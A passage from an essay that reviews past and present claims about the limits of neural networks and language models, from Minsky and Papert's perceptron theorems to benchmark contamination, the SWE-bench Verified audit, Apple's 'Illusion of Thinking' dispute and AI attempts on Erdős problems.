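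But the inference fails, because one process can bring about several things even if none of them can be reduced to another. Economics doesn't reduce to biology, yet biological evolution produced the animals that trade. Training on a very broad range of data could likewise improve a model's grasp of contracts, prices and physical objects at once. Whether it does depends on what training causes, which the independence of the levels doesn't settle. Bakshi also acknowledges that he has only one example of general intelligence to work from, the human one. That makes it hard to tell what every general intelligence must have from what people happen to have.

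Bakshi accepts that architectures already under development may turn out to have some of the properties. He ends with five predictions, each tied to a family of benchmarks and to a result that would count against it. If one fails, he will have to take that property off his list or explain why the benchmark didn't measure it. LeCun did not name a benchmark or a failing result for his pushed-table example.

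## What became of earlier limit claims about neural networks

Researchers have not yet had time to test Bakshi's predictions, but they have tested several of the limit claims that sceptics have made about neural networks since the 1960s. Optimists often cite the results as a reason to dismiss today's sceptics.

### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

In 1958, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple pictures. A perceptron computes a fixed set of yes-or-no features φ of a picture X, multiplies each by a weight α, and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold θ:

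α₁φ₁(X) + α₂φ₂(X) + … + αₙφₙ(X) > θ

Training changes only the weights and the threshold. Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, used this definition to prove what such machines cannot compute.

The best-known example is exclusive-or, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the only features are the inputs themselves. The perceptron then has to meet four conditions:

- Both inputs are 0 and the answer is "no", so 0 ≤ θ.
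- Only the first input is 1 and the answer is "yes", so α₁ > θ.
- Only the second input is 1 and the answer is "yes", so α₂ > θ.
- Both inputs are 1 and the answer is "no", so α₁ + α₂ ≤ θ.

If α₁ and α₂ are each greater than θ, their sum is greater than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so the sum is greater than θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights meet all the conditions, so training can't find any that do.

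A feature that depends on both inputs solves the problem. The product x₁x₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ > 0 gives the right answer in all four cases. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points of a picture a feature has to depend on. They proved that computing parity, or whether the number of black points is odd, requires at least one feature that depends on all n points in the picture. Parity depends only on the number m of black points, so we can average the weights over every rearrangement of the points. The weighted sum then becomes a polynomial in m, whose degree is at most the largest number of points that any one feature depends on. This polynomial must be above the threshold for odd m but not for even m, so it crosses the threshold n times as m goes from 0 to n. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

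They also proved that a perceptron cannot determine whether a figure is in one piece if each feature depends on only a small patch. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end would join the pieces, but changes at both ends would leave two pieces. If the perceptron classifies the single changes correctly, each of them raises the total above the threshold. No feature covers both ends, so making both changes raises the total by both amounts, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as being in one piece.

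These theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights and features that each depend on part of the picture. Minsky and Papert also defined the Gamba perceptron, in which every feature is itself a small perceptron that can take the whole picture as input. This is a network with a hidden layer, and it can compute parity. Hidden unit k outputs 1 if at least k points are black and 0 otherwise, and the output unit adds these values with weights +1, −1, +1 and so on. The total is 1 if the number of black points is odd and 0 if it is even.

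Minsky and Papert's claim about training networks with many layers was a conjecture. According to a reading guide by Liu, the last chapter of *Perceptrons* consists mostly of interpretation and brief lessons. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues would carry over to many layers. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and added that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem.

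The test came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation. Others had found versions of it earlier. The method replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, so a slight change in any weight slightly changes the output. The program then works backwards from the output to calculate which way to shift each weight to reduce the error. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks with a hidden layer to compute exclusive-or and parity, and wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism was misplaced.

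Minsky and Papert's conjecture about multilayer networks was wrong, since every LLM is a network of many layers trained by backpropagation. But nobody found the general convergence theorem they had imagined, and backpropagation can still settle on poor weights. Their theorems about single-layer machines remain true. For example, no perceptron whose features each cover only a small patch of the image can tell whether a figure is connected, however large the perceptron is.

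Many people remember the episode differently. Scaruffi writes in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that Minsky and Papert's book killed neural network research in the United States. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran used the term "official" interpretation for the belief that they had shown the whole approach to be hopeless. In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that this interpretation came from the rise of symbolic AI, whose researchers had their own funding and authorities to defend. Researchers could have read the results in other ways, and Olazaran found that people rewrote the official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Seymour Papert objected to the new version too, and in *One AI or Many?* (1988) he told it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, in which he had been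 given a part. He thought the book had shown much less than its readers believed.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity, and explained it by supposing that thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts by rules. A mind that has the parts and the rule for "loves" can form both thoughts. The networks of the time worked by association between units, and an engineer could build one that represented only the first thought as easily as one that represented both.

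Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that supporters of neural networks (connectionists) faced a dilemma. If a network has no representations built from parts by rules, it doesn't explain why thought is systematic. If it has them, it is just one way of building a symbolic system, as transistors are one way of building a computer, and the explanation comes from the symbolic theory.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's (1988) claim was about whether any neural network could explain the human mind, so a network that merely happened to be systematic would not refute it. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned it into a testable question about what networks can do. Their dataset, SCAN, has 20,910 commands such as "jump twice" or "walk left and run", each with one correct series of actions. They trained 180 versions of the recurrent networks then common in machine translation, which read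 a sentence one word at a time, and tested them on commands left out of the training.

| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", taught only on its own | 90.3% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", taught only on its own | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easier because its action also occurs in other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had seen it in many contexts. With "jump" they had to rely on its similarity to "walk" and "run", which they almost never did. After training on 8 commands that combined "jump" with other words, they got 38% of the remaining ones right, and after 32 they got 88%. The networks could therefore learn the pattern, but they learned it from many examples rather than from a rule. Some of their mistakes would be bizarre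 in a person, as when one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed at "jump right and turn left".

Other researchers soon disputed what the test measured. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Lake, Baroni and João Loula introduced tests that only recombined familiar words. The networks generalised considerably in some of them, but still not systematically. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported much better results from a network that processed word order and meaning separately. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, also did better than recurrent ones, but their errors showed no pattern suggesting they had mastered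 a rule.

Lake and Baroni had suggested that networks might learn to extract rules if they practised on many small languages with similar rules. In 2023 they reported in *Nature* that a version of this idea had worked. In each round of training, a small transformer saw a few examples from a new artificial language, in which nonsense words stood for coloured circles or for operations such as repetition, and then had to follow new instructions. After 100,000 rounds, its answers followed the rules of a test language about 82% of the time, compared with 81% for 25 people. The same kind of training reduced errors on SCAN's "jump" test to below 1%, but the network failed completely on the longer sequences.

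Language models later solved those too. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google prompted a version of GPT-3 with 14 worked examples that showed how to split a command into parts. The model got more than 99% of the long commands right, compared with 16% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, although a short script expanded the repetitions in its output. This is a weaker test of systematicity than the original, because SCAN had been public for years and a model trained on the web has seen "jump" in many combinations.

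Later researchers succeeded with different designs or different training, so the 2017 result for recurrent networks still stands, but it failed as a general limit on what neural networks can do. The dispute over explanation remains open, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's defenders can reply that Lake and Baroni rewarded their network for being systematic, whereas a theory of the mind should explain why people are systematic. But people who want to know what AI can achieve don't have to settle this, because a network that is "merely" one way of building a symbolic system has all the abilities of that system.

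### Chomsky on impossible languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that language models learn too much. In March 2023 he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible", and learn real languages no more easily than ones no human could acquire. He concluded that such programs can't explain how people learn language.

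Linguists believe that no human language has grammatical rules based on counting words. English speakers turn "The dog in the corner will bark" into a question by moving "will", the sixth word, to the front. In "The dog will bark", the word they move is the third. The rule depends on how words group into phrases, and a language that formed questions by always moving the third word to the front would be impossible in Chomsky's sense.

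Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim on GPT-2 small, a model with about 0.1 billion parameters. They altered a collection of English text and trained new models from scratch on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words of every sentence, at random or by a fixed rule for each sentence length, and in others they reversed all or part of the sentence. In a third group of versions they removed the ending from each verb and put a marker for it four words later, so that "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. A lower figure means the model has learned the language better.

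The models learned unaltered English best and randomly shuffled English worst. The differences were small for the reversed languages and smaller for the displaced markers. Kallini and colleagues therefore looked at the markers separately and found that the models predicted them with more confidence when they came directly after the verb. They concluded that their results strongly challenge Chomsky's claim.

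Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. A random shuffle has no order to learn, and a different fixed shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many languages instead of one, so any learner would find these languages harder. Bowers and Mitchell gave more weight to the finding that the models learned several other impossible languages almost as easily as English, which people supposedly cannot do.

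Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, found a flaw in the marker experiment. Unlike its control, the impossible language both used a counting rule and separated the marker from the verb. The distance alone may have made it harder for the models to learn. A fair control would also separate the two, but by a phrase (the verb's object), as in "He clean it S with a big red broom". The counting language instead has "He clean it with a big S red broom".

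Tests in other languages gave mixed results. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages and on shuffled or reversed versions of each. In every language except Italian, the real version had a lower perplexity than all the altered ones throughout training. But one shuffled form of English was easier for the models than real Russian, Turkish or Arabic. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) compared real and altered versions of nine languages. The real one was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, and chance alone would give 27. Their count ignores the size of each difference, and they admit that technical choices, such as how they split text into tokens, could have changed the results. Papers from 2026 also disagree. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reported that models learn natural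 and impossible languages differently. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), the results favored natural English over one altered version but favored another altered version over natural English.

All of this might have applied only to small models. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the altered English than on a matching control.

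| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence reversed | 1.1% | −0.5% | not reported |
| Verb marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| New random shuffle for each sentence | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

The larger models learned the counting language almost as well as English. They did worse on the random shuffle, where the gap with English grew with model size within the Qwen family, from 33.6% to 39.3%. Jia and colleagues conclude that scale brings the models closer to what Chomsky described. But the large models had already learned English, so they may only have had to learn to undo the changes made to it. A proper repeat of Kallini and colleagues' test would require training large models from scratch on the impossible languages.

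Taken literally, Chomsky's claim covers every impossible language, and the fixed shuffles refute it. The narrower claim, that models easily learn some languages that people can't, has survived so far. Kallini and Potts (2025) point out in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* that raising children on impossible languages would be deeply unethical, so nobody can directly test whether people could learn them. Whether the narrower claim is true hardly affects whether language models can reach general intelligence, because a model that learns everything a child can, and more, may be a poor theory of how children learn without being any less capable.

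### Marcus on GPT-2

In early 2020, Gary Marcus published a set of prompts that GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completed incorrectly. One described six frogs on a log, of which two leave and three join, and GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. Another said that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet picked them up, and GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". Marcus inferred that the model did not keep track of the events a text describes. He considered GPT-2 a fair test of the idea that a system could learn to understand by predicting text, and he thought the idea had failed. He was already recommending hybrid systems instead.

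OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months later, with almost the same design and over a hundred times as many parameters. Users tried Marcus's prompts on it, and it completed many of them sensibly. Marcus and Ernest Davis wrote new prompts that August and judged that GPT-3 failed on about half. One described a thirsty person with a cold who had added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. The blogger Scott Alexander showed that by 2022 a newer version of GPT-3 handled most of the new prompts as well.

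Marcus replied that OpenAI may have trained the newer model on the published failures, and that he could easily find more of the same kind. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI checked for this kind of memorisation by writing over a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems. The leading models did about equally well on both sets, so memorised answers can't explain why those models can count frogs.

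Marcus also replied that his claim concerned pure scaling, which he still expected to fall short of reliable general intelligence. This is consistent with what he wrote in 2020, and a model that answers all his prompts doesn't refute it. But the first improvement, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, came almost entirely from scaling, so the GPT-2 failures he had presented as evidence of a basic limit were largely due to the model's small size. The later improvements are harder to attribute, because OpenAI had by then added training on people's ratings. Leading laboratories no longer rely on scaling next-token prediction alone, so his claim about pure scaling may never get a decisive test.

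### What the four cases are evidence for

Optimists argue that since earlier limit claims failed, the current ones probably will too. How far that argument applies to today's architectures depends partly on what changed between each earlier claim and the success that counted against it.

| Claim | What changed before the success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Many-layered perceptrons are a sterile extension | A method for training hidden layers | Conjecture refuted, theorems intact |
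| Neural networks cannot be systematic | Different designs and training, then much larger models | Ability shown in tests, explanation disputed |
| Language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones | Nothing, since small models already found some harder | Refuted for some languages, not for others |
| GPT-2's failures reveal a limit of predicting text | About a hundred times more parameters, then training on human ratings | Inference refuted, claim about pure scaling open |

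Only GPT-3 overcame a supposed limit mainly through size. A bigger version of the perceptron that Minsky and Papert analysed would not have helped, and no one has shown that a bigger network trained as in 2017 would have either. These cases are evidence that neural networks in general go further than sceptics expect. They give little support to the view that today's LLMs only need to grow, because engineers usually had to invent something first. LeCun could cite the history of the perceptron in support of his world models, which are also neural networks.

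The examples are also a biased sample, because a failed limit claim makes a good story, especially if its author was famous. Suppose sceptics had made 100 limit claims, of which 20 failed, and writers remembered all the failures but only one in ten of the rest. They would discuss 20 failures and 8 other claims, so 71% of their examples would be failures, compared with 20% of all the claims. In his chronology of AI, Scaruffi includes a supposed proof by the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel that machine translation was impossible. Bar-Hillel's example was "The box was in the pen", and translating it requires the knowledge that a box may fit in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen. People remember that machines now translate, but the dictionary-based programs he was criticising never solved that problem in general.

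Experiments can refute a limit claim but not prove it, which makes the bias worse. A list of limit claims that experiments have settled will therefore contain only refuted ones, even if most limit claims are true. True limit claims are either theorems, such as the result on connectedness, or claims that people still describe as open.

Optimists have also made predictions that failed. In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine able to read Shakespeare and grease a car was three to eight years away. In 1993, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that the means to create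 superhuman intelligence would exist within 30 years. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. That period has also passed, though whether he was wrong depends on what he meant by "smarter".

Missed predictions of when AGI would arrive don't show that it is impossible, since it could still arrive later. Sceptics' failed examples of what LLMs could never do are also weak evidence about the final outcome. Even if LLMs stop just short of general intelligence, they will pass many tests on the way, and anyone who called one of those tests impossible will have been wrong.

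These cases give some evidence about which arguments to trust. Minsky and Papert's theorems have held for more than half a century, but only for a narrow class of machines. Their unproven judgment about other machines was wrong. Arguments based on one model's mistakes did badly. Marcus's frog example held for only a few months, and Bender and Koller's addition example failed before the conference for their paper. Lake and Baroni's result held longer, and they learned more from it, because they varied one thing at a time and identified what the networks seemed to lack. This also helped them decide what to try next, and six years later they refuted the general version of their own pessimistic result.

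A fairer count would begin with a complete list of claims written down before the results were known. Marcus's 2018 critique of deep learning comes close, since it names ten weaknesses, although he chose them all himself. Two of his claims, that deep learning has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure and that it struggles with open-ended inference, look much weaker now than they did then. Others have held up well, including that it needs enormous amounts of data, that it is hard to see how it reaches its answers, and that its users can't fully trust it.

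## What test successes and failures show

One sound success refutes the claim that no system of a given kind can do a task, but a failure leaves open whether the same model would succeed if asked differently, and whether the next model would succeed. GPT-2 gave the wrong answer to Marcus's question about the number of frogs on a log, which showed only that GPT-2 did not work out the total when given that prompt. GPT-3 answered correctly a few months later, which refuted the claim that language models were unable to do it.

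Test successes and failures both need further premises to lead to a conclusion about general intelligence. An optimist who argues from a success must also assume that only a generally intelligent system could do the task. That assumption is false for multiplying eight-digit numbers, which most people can't do in their heads but a pocket calculator can. A sceptic who argues from a failure must assume three things: that the model could not have done the task under better conditions, that no other model with that architecture could do it, and that general intelligence requires the ability to do it.

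### Contamination and construct validity

A test success is sound evidence of ability only if the model did not already have the answer. Contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants of them in a model's training data, is hard to avoid because developers collect training text from the web, where researchers publish their benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites a science benchmark that combines fixed public questions with new questions generated by a program. GPT-4 answered 65% of the fixed physics questions correctly but only 26% of the new ones. The new questions may also have been harder, which could explain part of the gap.

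Developers can also raise a model's score without a leak, by training it on problems that resemble a well-known test. Fodor compares this to coaching for an IQ test, which improves a person's score but makes it a worse predictor of how they will do at other things. The improvement can still be real, since OpenAI trained its o3 preview on public ARC-AGI tasks and the model then solved tasks it had not seen. But a score that developers have worked towards is weaker evidence of how a model will do on tasks nobody prepared it for, which matter most for generality.

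Even a clean score may not measure what people think it measures. A test has construct validity if there is strong evidence that it measures the ability it is named after. In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) point out that a scholar and an answer key would both score 100% on an exam, though the answer key understands nothing. They also describe a laboratory puzzle about which food to eat first. The cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, found the best solution faster than chimpanzees, orangutans and one researcher's four-year-old daughter. The puzzle happened to suit the wrasse, which evolved to distinguish the fish it regularly cleans from passing visitors and treat them differently, so its success is not strong evidence of general intelligence.

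Fodor similarly objects to tests for language models because a problem that requires deep insight from a person may not require it from a machine. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, human experts did twice as well as non-experts on the easier questions and four times as well on the hardest. The models he discusses scored about the same on the easier questions as on the hardest, and he suspects that they relied on superficial shortcuts. The result suggests that models and people find different things hard, but models could use a different method from people without relying on shortcuts. Fodor was writing in February 2025, mostly about models that developers have since replaced.

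Construct validity matters more for some claims than for others. If a sceptic says that no language model can reason, both sides have to agree that the test measures reasoning. If the claim is that no language model will ever fix a certain bug, any working fix refutes it unless the model copied the fix.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, then writes a fix. It solves the problem if the repaired program passes hidden tests. OpenAI published this version in August 2024, after experts had screened 1,699 problems for mistakes, and developers soon used it as a standard measure of programming ability.

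By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were to blame. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

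- In 49 problems, the tests insisted on details that the description left out. One imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix failed if its author had picked another name.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical routine, while the tests covered three.
- The other seven had various other faults.

These flaws make scores too low, but contamination has the opposite effect. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies to find out what they remembered. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash recited a problem's description and the exact fix when given only its identification number. A problem can also have both faults. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had thought almost impossible, and in one of them the tests required a parameter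 that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

The 82 flawed problems make up 59.4% of the problems that gave o3 trouble, but 16.4% of the full set of 500. A perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score 83.6%. The 19% of problems that models still fail therefore don't show what models are unable to do. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is also weak evidence of greater ability, because better memory of the solutions could account for it.

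The audit casts less doubt on the broader finding that language models can repair real software. Most problems in the set were outside the audit, and the models' fixes for those made the programs pass their tests. Some of these fixes were probably memorised too, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many, and nothing in the audit suggests that all were.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that set too.

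### Competence, performance and elicitation

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. In the 1960s, Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, which is what they know about their language, from their performance, which is what they say when they are tired, distracted or halfway through a long sentence. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to machines in 2020. Image-recognition networks, for example, sometimes change their answer when someone adds noise too faint for people to notice. People may be unaffected just because the human eye's resolution is too limited to see the noise, so the difference doesn't prove that the networks recognise objects in a completely different way. Firestone proposed that researchers make comparisons "species-fair" by giving machines human limitations, giving people the machine's limitations, or giving each a version of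 the task that suits it.

A language model's test results depend a lot on elicitation, which is testers' effort to get the model to show what it can do. They can change the prompt, provide tools, allow more time or train the model further. Zhou and colleagues raised one model's score on the long SCAN commands from 16% to over 99% by changing the worked examples in the prompt, and GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depended heavily on the software around it. Elicitation goes too far if the prompt contains the solution, because the test then measures only whether the model can read it.

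The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that people judge language models with two kinds of human-centred bias. One is to assume that a model's failure always means it lacks the ability. They describe three other possible causes:

- The format may make extra demands. A model that is asked whether a sentence is grammatical has to talk about grammar as well as know it. Testers can instead compare the probabilities it gives to a correct and an incorrect version of the sentence.
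- The model may have too little room to compute, for instance because it has to answer without a chain of thought.
- One process inside the network may interfere with another. A small network can learn a general method for arithmetic while the answers it memorised earlier still control its output.

Researchers found that language models handled deeply nested sentences worse than people did, but the comparison was unfair because the people had received training and the models hadn't. When Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind put a few examples in the prompt, the best model made fewer errors than the people.

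The other bias is to dismiss a success because the model didn't achieve it in a human way. Fodor comes close to this when he discusses a study in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments better than experts did. Other researchers trained models on articles with all the letters in reverse order, and these models did slightly better still. Fodor concludes that the models don't use the features of a text that people use, which is probably right. But they can still predict experiments if their method keeps working on new ones.

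Someone who blames a model's failure on the test conditions has to name the condition, change it and test the model again. If the model then succeeds, it already had the ability. If it keeps failing after several such changes, the sceptic's explanation, that the model lacks the ability, becomes the better one.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

A dispute over a paper from Apple shows how hard it can be to interpret a failure. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could gradually increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless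 their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

The models had to write out every move without tools, and a program checked the moves. On easy puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did at least as well as the reasoning versions. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning versions did better. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

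Lawsen (2025) raised several objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he credits mostly to the model Claude Opus. The clearest was that the models scored zero on some River Crossing puzzles that had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three. Apple's revised paper leaves those puzzles out. It also points out that models mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

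Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. At his estimate of ten tokens per move, 13 disks require about 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. But accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, which require only about 2,550. He suggested that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and he quoted an output that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't explain the typical failure with eight disks, which was an illegal or wrong move around move 40 of 255.

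His third objection concerned the form of the answer. When he asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always produced a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is no evidence of reasoning. They are right about contamination. But they also found that giving the models the method in the prompt made no difference, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure rather than finding one.

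A constant error rate per move would also look like a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If its error rate was constant, it was about 0.7% per move, and its chances of solving puzzles with other numbers of disks would be as follows.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of making no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
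| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

R1 did collapse at nine disks. This doesn't explain everything, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake before the 50th move with twelve. Still, the collapse alone doesn't prove that a model's reasoning stops working at some level of difficulty.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that the length of the answer couldn't be the problem, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, struggling with as few as four disks because they got stuck in loops. In River Crossing, the model easily solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat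 for four. These puzzles are simple despite their size, because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and this can be repeated until everyone is over. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

The failures Apple reported were therefore partly real and partly caused by the test. Models in 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures without tools, and they did poorly on tightly constrained puzzles even when the solutions were short. The suggestion of a fundamental barrier went beyond this evidence, and later results count against it. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about two thirds of Corrêa and colleagues' planning problems without tools.

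### Does one success in ten count?

"Can" may mean "sometimes succeeds" or "reliably succeeds". The philosopher Anthony Kenny observed that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull's-eye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. But nobody writes a correct 255-move solution by luck, so a model that does so once in ten tries has a method that works, though unreliably. Its success refutes "no LLM can solve the puzzle" but not "no LLM can solve it reliably".

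How useful such a model is depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct answer. If a program can check each attempt, a model that succeeds 10% of the time can still be useful, because 44 independent attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one success. Without a checker, the user gets on average nine wrong answers for every right one and can't tell which is which. If a job needs five such steps in a row, the model will complete it about once in 100,000 tries.

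Repeated failures set only an upper limit on a model's success rate. Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times per model. If a model fails all 25 times, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 11%. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran ten tries, and if all ten fail, the limit is 26%. Failed tests support a claim about the success rate under certain conditions, but showing that a model cannot succeed takes more evidence.

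Sceptics can nearly always find mistakes in a capable model, and Marcus has been especially good at it. But people make mistakes too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, more than four in five people judged that a woman described as politically active was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists didn't conclude from this that people can't reason. Fodor thinks the cases differ, because people slip through inattention or poor memory while language models fail to learn a problem's structure. That may be true of some errors, but researchers have to show it for each kind.

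The pattern of a model's mistakes can help show whether it has a general ability. Random slips that it corrects on rechecking resemble human lapses of attention, while errors that depend on irrelevant details are stronger evidence that the ability is missing. Fodor cites a study in which GPT-4 got nearly every question right on some versions of a test about other people's beliefs, and every question wrong on two slightly different versions. A model with a general grasp of beliefs should not do that, so its high scores on the easier versions probably came from something narrower. For a claim that an architecture can't reach human-level ability, the fair comparison is with how often people make mistakes under the same conditions, with the same time and access to notes.

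### Tests on unsolved problems

A model cannot have memorised an answer that nobody knows. Mathematics has many unsolved problems, and a favourite source of them is the collection of more than a thousand problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website.

"Unsolved" can mean only that the person keeping the list doesn't know of a solution. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* notes that in an earlier case of this kind, the model had only found a published solution. The mathematician Terence Tao confirmed the first largely autonomous solution in January 2026, but warned that many of the problems are easy and that few people had tried them.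 That same month, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a database of AI attempts in which only 1% to 2% had succeeded.

Like Mossel, Tao later complained that such evidence leaves out failed attempts and human help. He added that companies often don't disclose what an attempt cost. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed a test to avoid these problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026, whose solutions would each merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It works without human help or internet access, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per conjecture.

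Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, gives the first results, from September, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI also let Astra try again with larger budgets and different software. These extra attempts don't count towards its score, but they brought the total solved to five.

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
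|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Lean checks the proofs, so a proof found in only one of three attempts is as valid as one found in all three. The three problems missing from the official score each cost more than $300 to solve, so the spending limit explains at least part of why that score is two rather than five.

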